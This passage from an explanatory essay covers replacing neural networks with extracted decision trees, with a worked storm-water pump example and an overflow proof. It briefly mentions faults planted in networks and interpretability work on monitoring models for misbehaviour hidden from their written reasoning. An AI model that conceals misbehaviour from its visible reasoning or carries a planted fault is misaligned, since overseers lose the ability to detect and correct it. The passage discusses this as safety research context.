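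Simplification might also remove a fault that someone planted in the original network, or a safeguard that its developers added. Either could happen without affecting ordinary test scores, so the simplified version needs its own safety tests even if the original passed.

Once a tree has replaced a network, reading the tree explains the system now in use but is no longer good evidence of how the network behaved, especially if the tree has been repaired, as the Pong tree was. Zhou's two goals may then matter to different people. Someone investigating an accident that the old network caused needs fidelity, while the engineer choosing its replacement needs accuracy.

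### Large models

Checkable surrogates exist for small or narrow systems, such as recurrent networks that recognize simple languages, physical simulations with a known structure, and controllers with a few inputs. Nobody has one for a large language model. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, replacing just three layers of even a small language model with formulas clearly damaged it.

Two of the groups best placed to change this now have other goals. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. It now gives more weight to work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misbehaviour that doesn't show in their written reasoning. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering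 at Google DeepMind. Monitoring and investigation need only a partial account of a model, whereas a surrogate has to do everything the original is used for.

Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that the field misread the early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts together. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, extraction from large models would have a much better starting point, but someone would still have to work out how the neurons combine and write that down in a form that runs. Describing most neurons also isn't enough to replace the network if the remaining ones handle rare cases.

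### A worked decision

In this invented example, a network controls the pump of a storm-water tank that overflows at 320 cm. Once a minute, the network reads 12 sensors and sets the pump to off, slow or fast. Slow pumping lowers the water by 6 cm a minute and fast pumping by 12 cm, while rain raises it. In the training data the inflow never exceeded 7 cm a minute. An engineer extracts a decision tree that uses only two of the sensors:

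1. If the inflow is below 1 cm a minute, turn the pump off.
2. Otherwise, if the level is above 300 cm, pump fast.
3. Otherwise, if the level is above 200 cm, pump slowly.
4. Otherwise, turn the pump off.

Before testing, she specifies the shift as storms with an inflow of up to 10 cm a minute. She then simulates 1,000 ordinary days and 1,000 with storms. As a control, she trains a second network with a larger penalty for high water.

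| Controller | Electricity per ordinary day | Ordinary days with an overflow | Storm days with an overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 40 kWh | 0 | 18 |
| Extracted tree | 43 kWh | 0 | 0 |
| Retrained network | 42 kWh | 0 | 2 |

The tree is clearly better than the original network in storms. Its lead over the retrained network is only two days in 1,000, too few to show a real difference. Better generalization is therefore a poor reason to replace the network here, though a proof could justify it.

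She tries to prove that the tank never overflows if the level starts at or below 300 cm and the inflow stays at or below 10 cm a minute. The solver finds a counterexample in which the level starts at 300 cm and the inflow stays at 0.9 cm a minute. The first rule keeps the pump off, and the tank overflows after 23 minutes. In the training data the inflow was that low only when the tank was nearly empty, so the rule is a shortcut. The overflow never appeared in the simulations because the rain in them always stopped soon after a storm. When she runs the original network on the same case, it turns the pump on.

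She deletes the first rule, repeats the simulations and gets the same results. The proof is now short enough to do by hand. The level can pass 300 cm only while the pump is running slowly, and then by at most 10 − 6 = 4 cm. Above 300 cm the pump runs fast and the level falls by at least 2 cm a minute, so it never exceeds 304 cm.

That assumes perfect equipment. If the level sensor can be wrong by 5 cm and the pump responds a minute late, the highest possible level is 313 cm, which is still safe. With an inflow of 14 cm a minute, the water rises even when the pump runs fast, so no controller could prevent an overflow for long.

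The engineer also considers using the tree to flag disagreements with the network, but nobody is on duty at night to settle them. It would work better to keep the original network but force the pump to run fast whenever the sensor reads above a certain level. The tree's threshold of 300 cm is too high for this. The network might have left the pump off, and with the same sensor error and delay the water could rise from 305 cm to 315 and then 325. With a threshold of 290 cm, it peaks at 315 cm. The water seldom gets that high on ordinary days, so the restricted network still uses about 40 kWh.

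The restricted network is therefore as safe from overflow as the tree, under the same assumptions, and saves about 1,100 kWh a year. For a single pump, she decides the saving isn't worth maintaining a network that no one can read, so she deploys the repaired tree. With a hundred pumps, she would probably have kept the networks and added the restriction. In both cases, she would need an alarm for inflows above 10 cm a minute, where neither proof applies.
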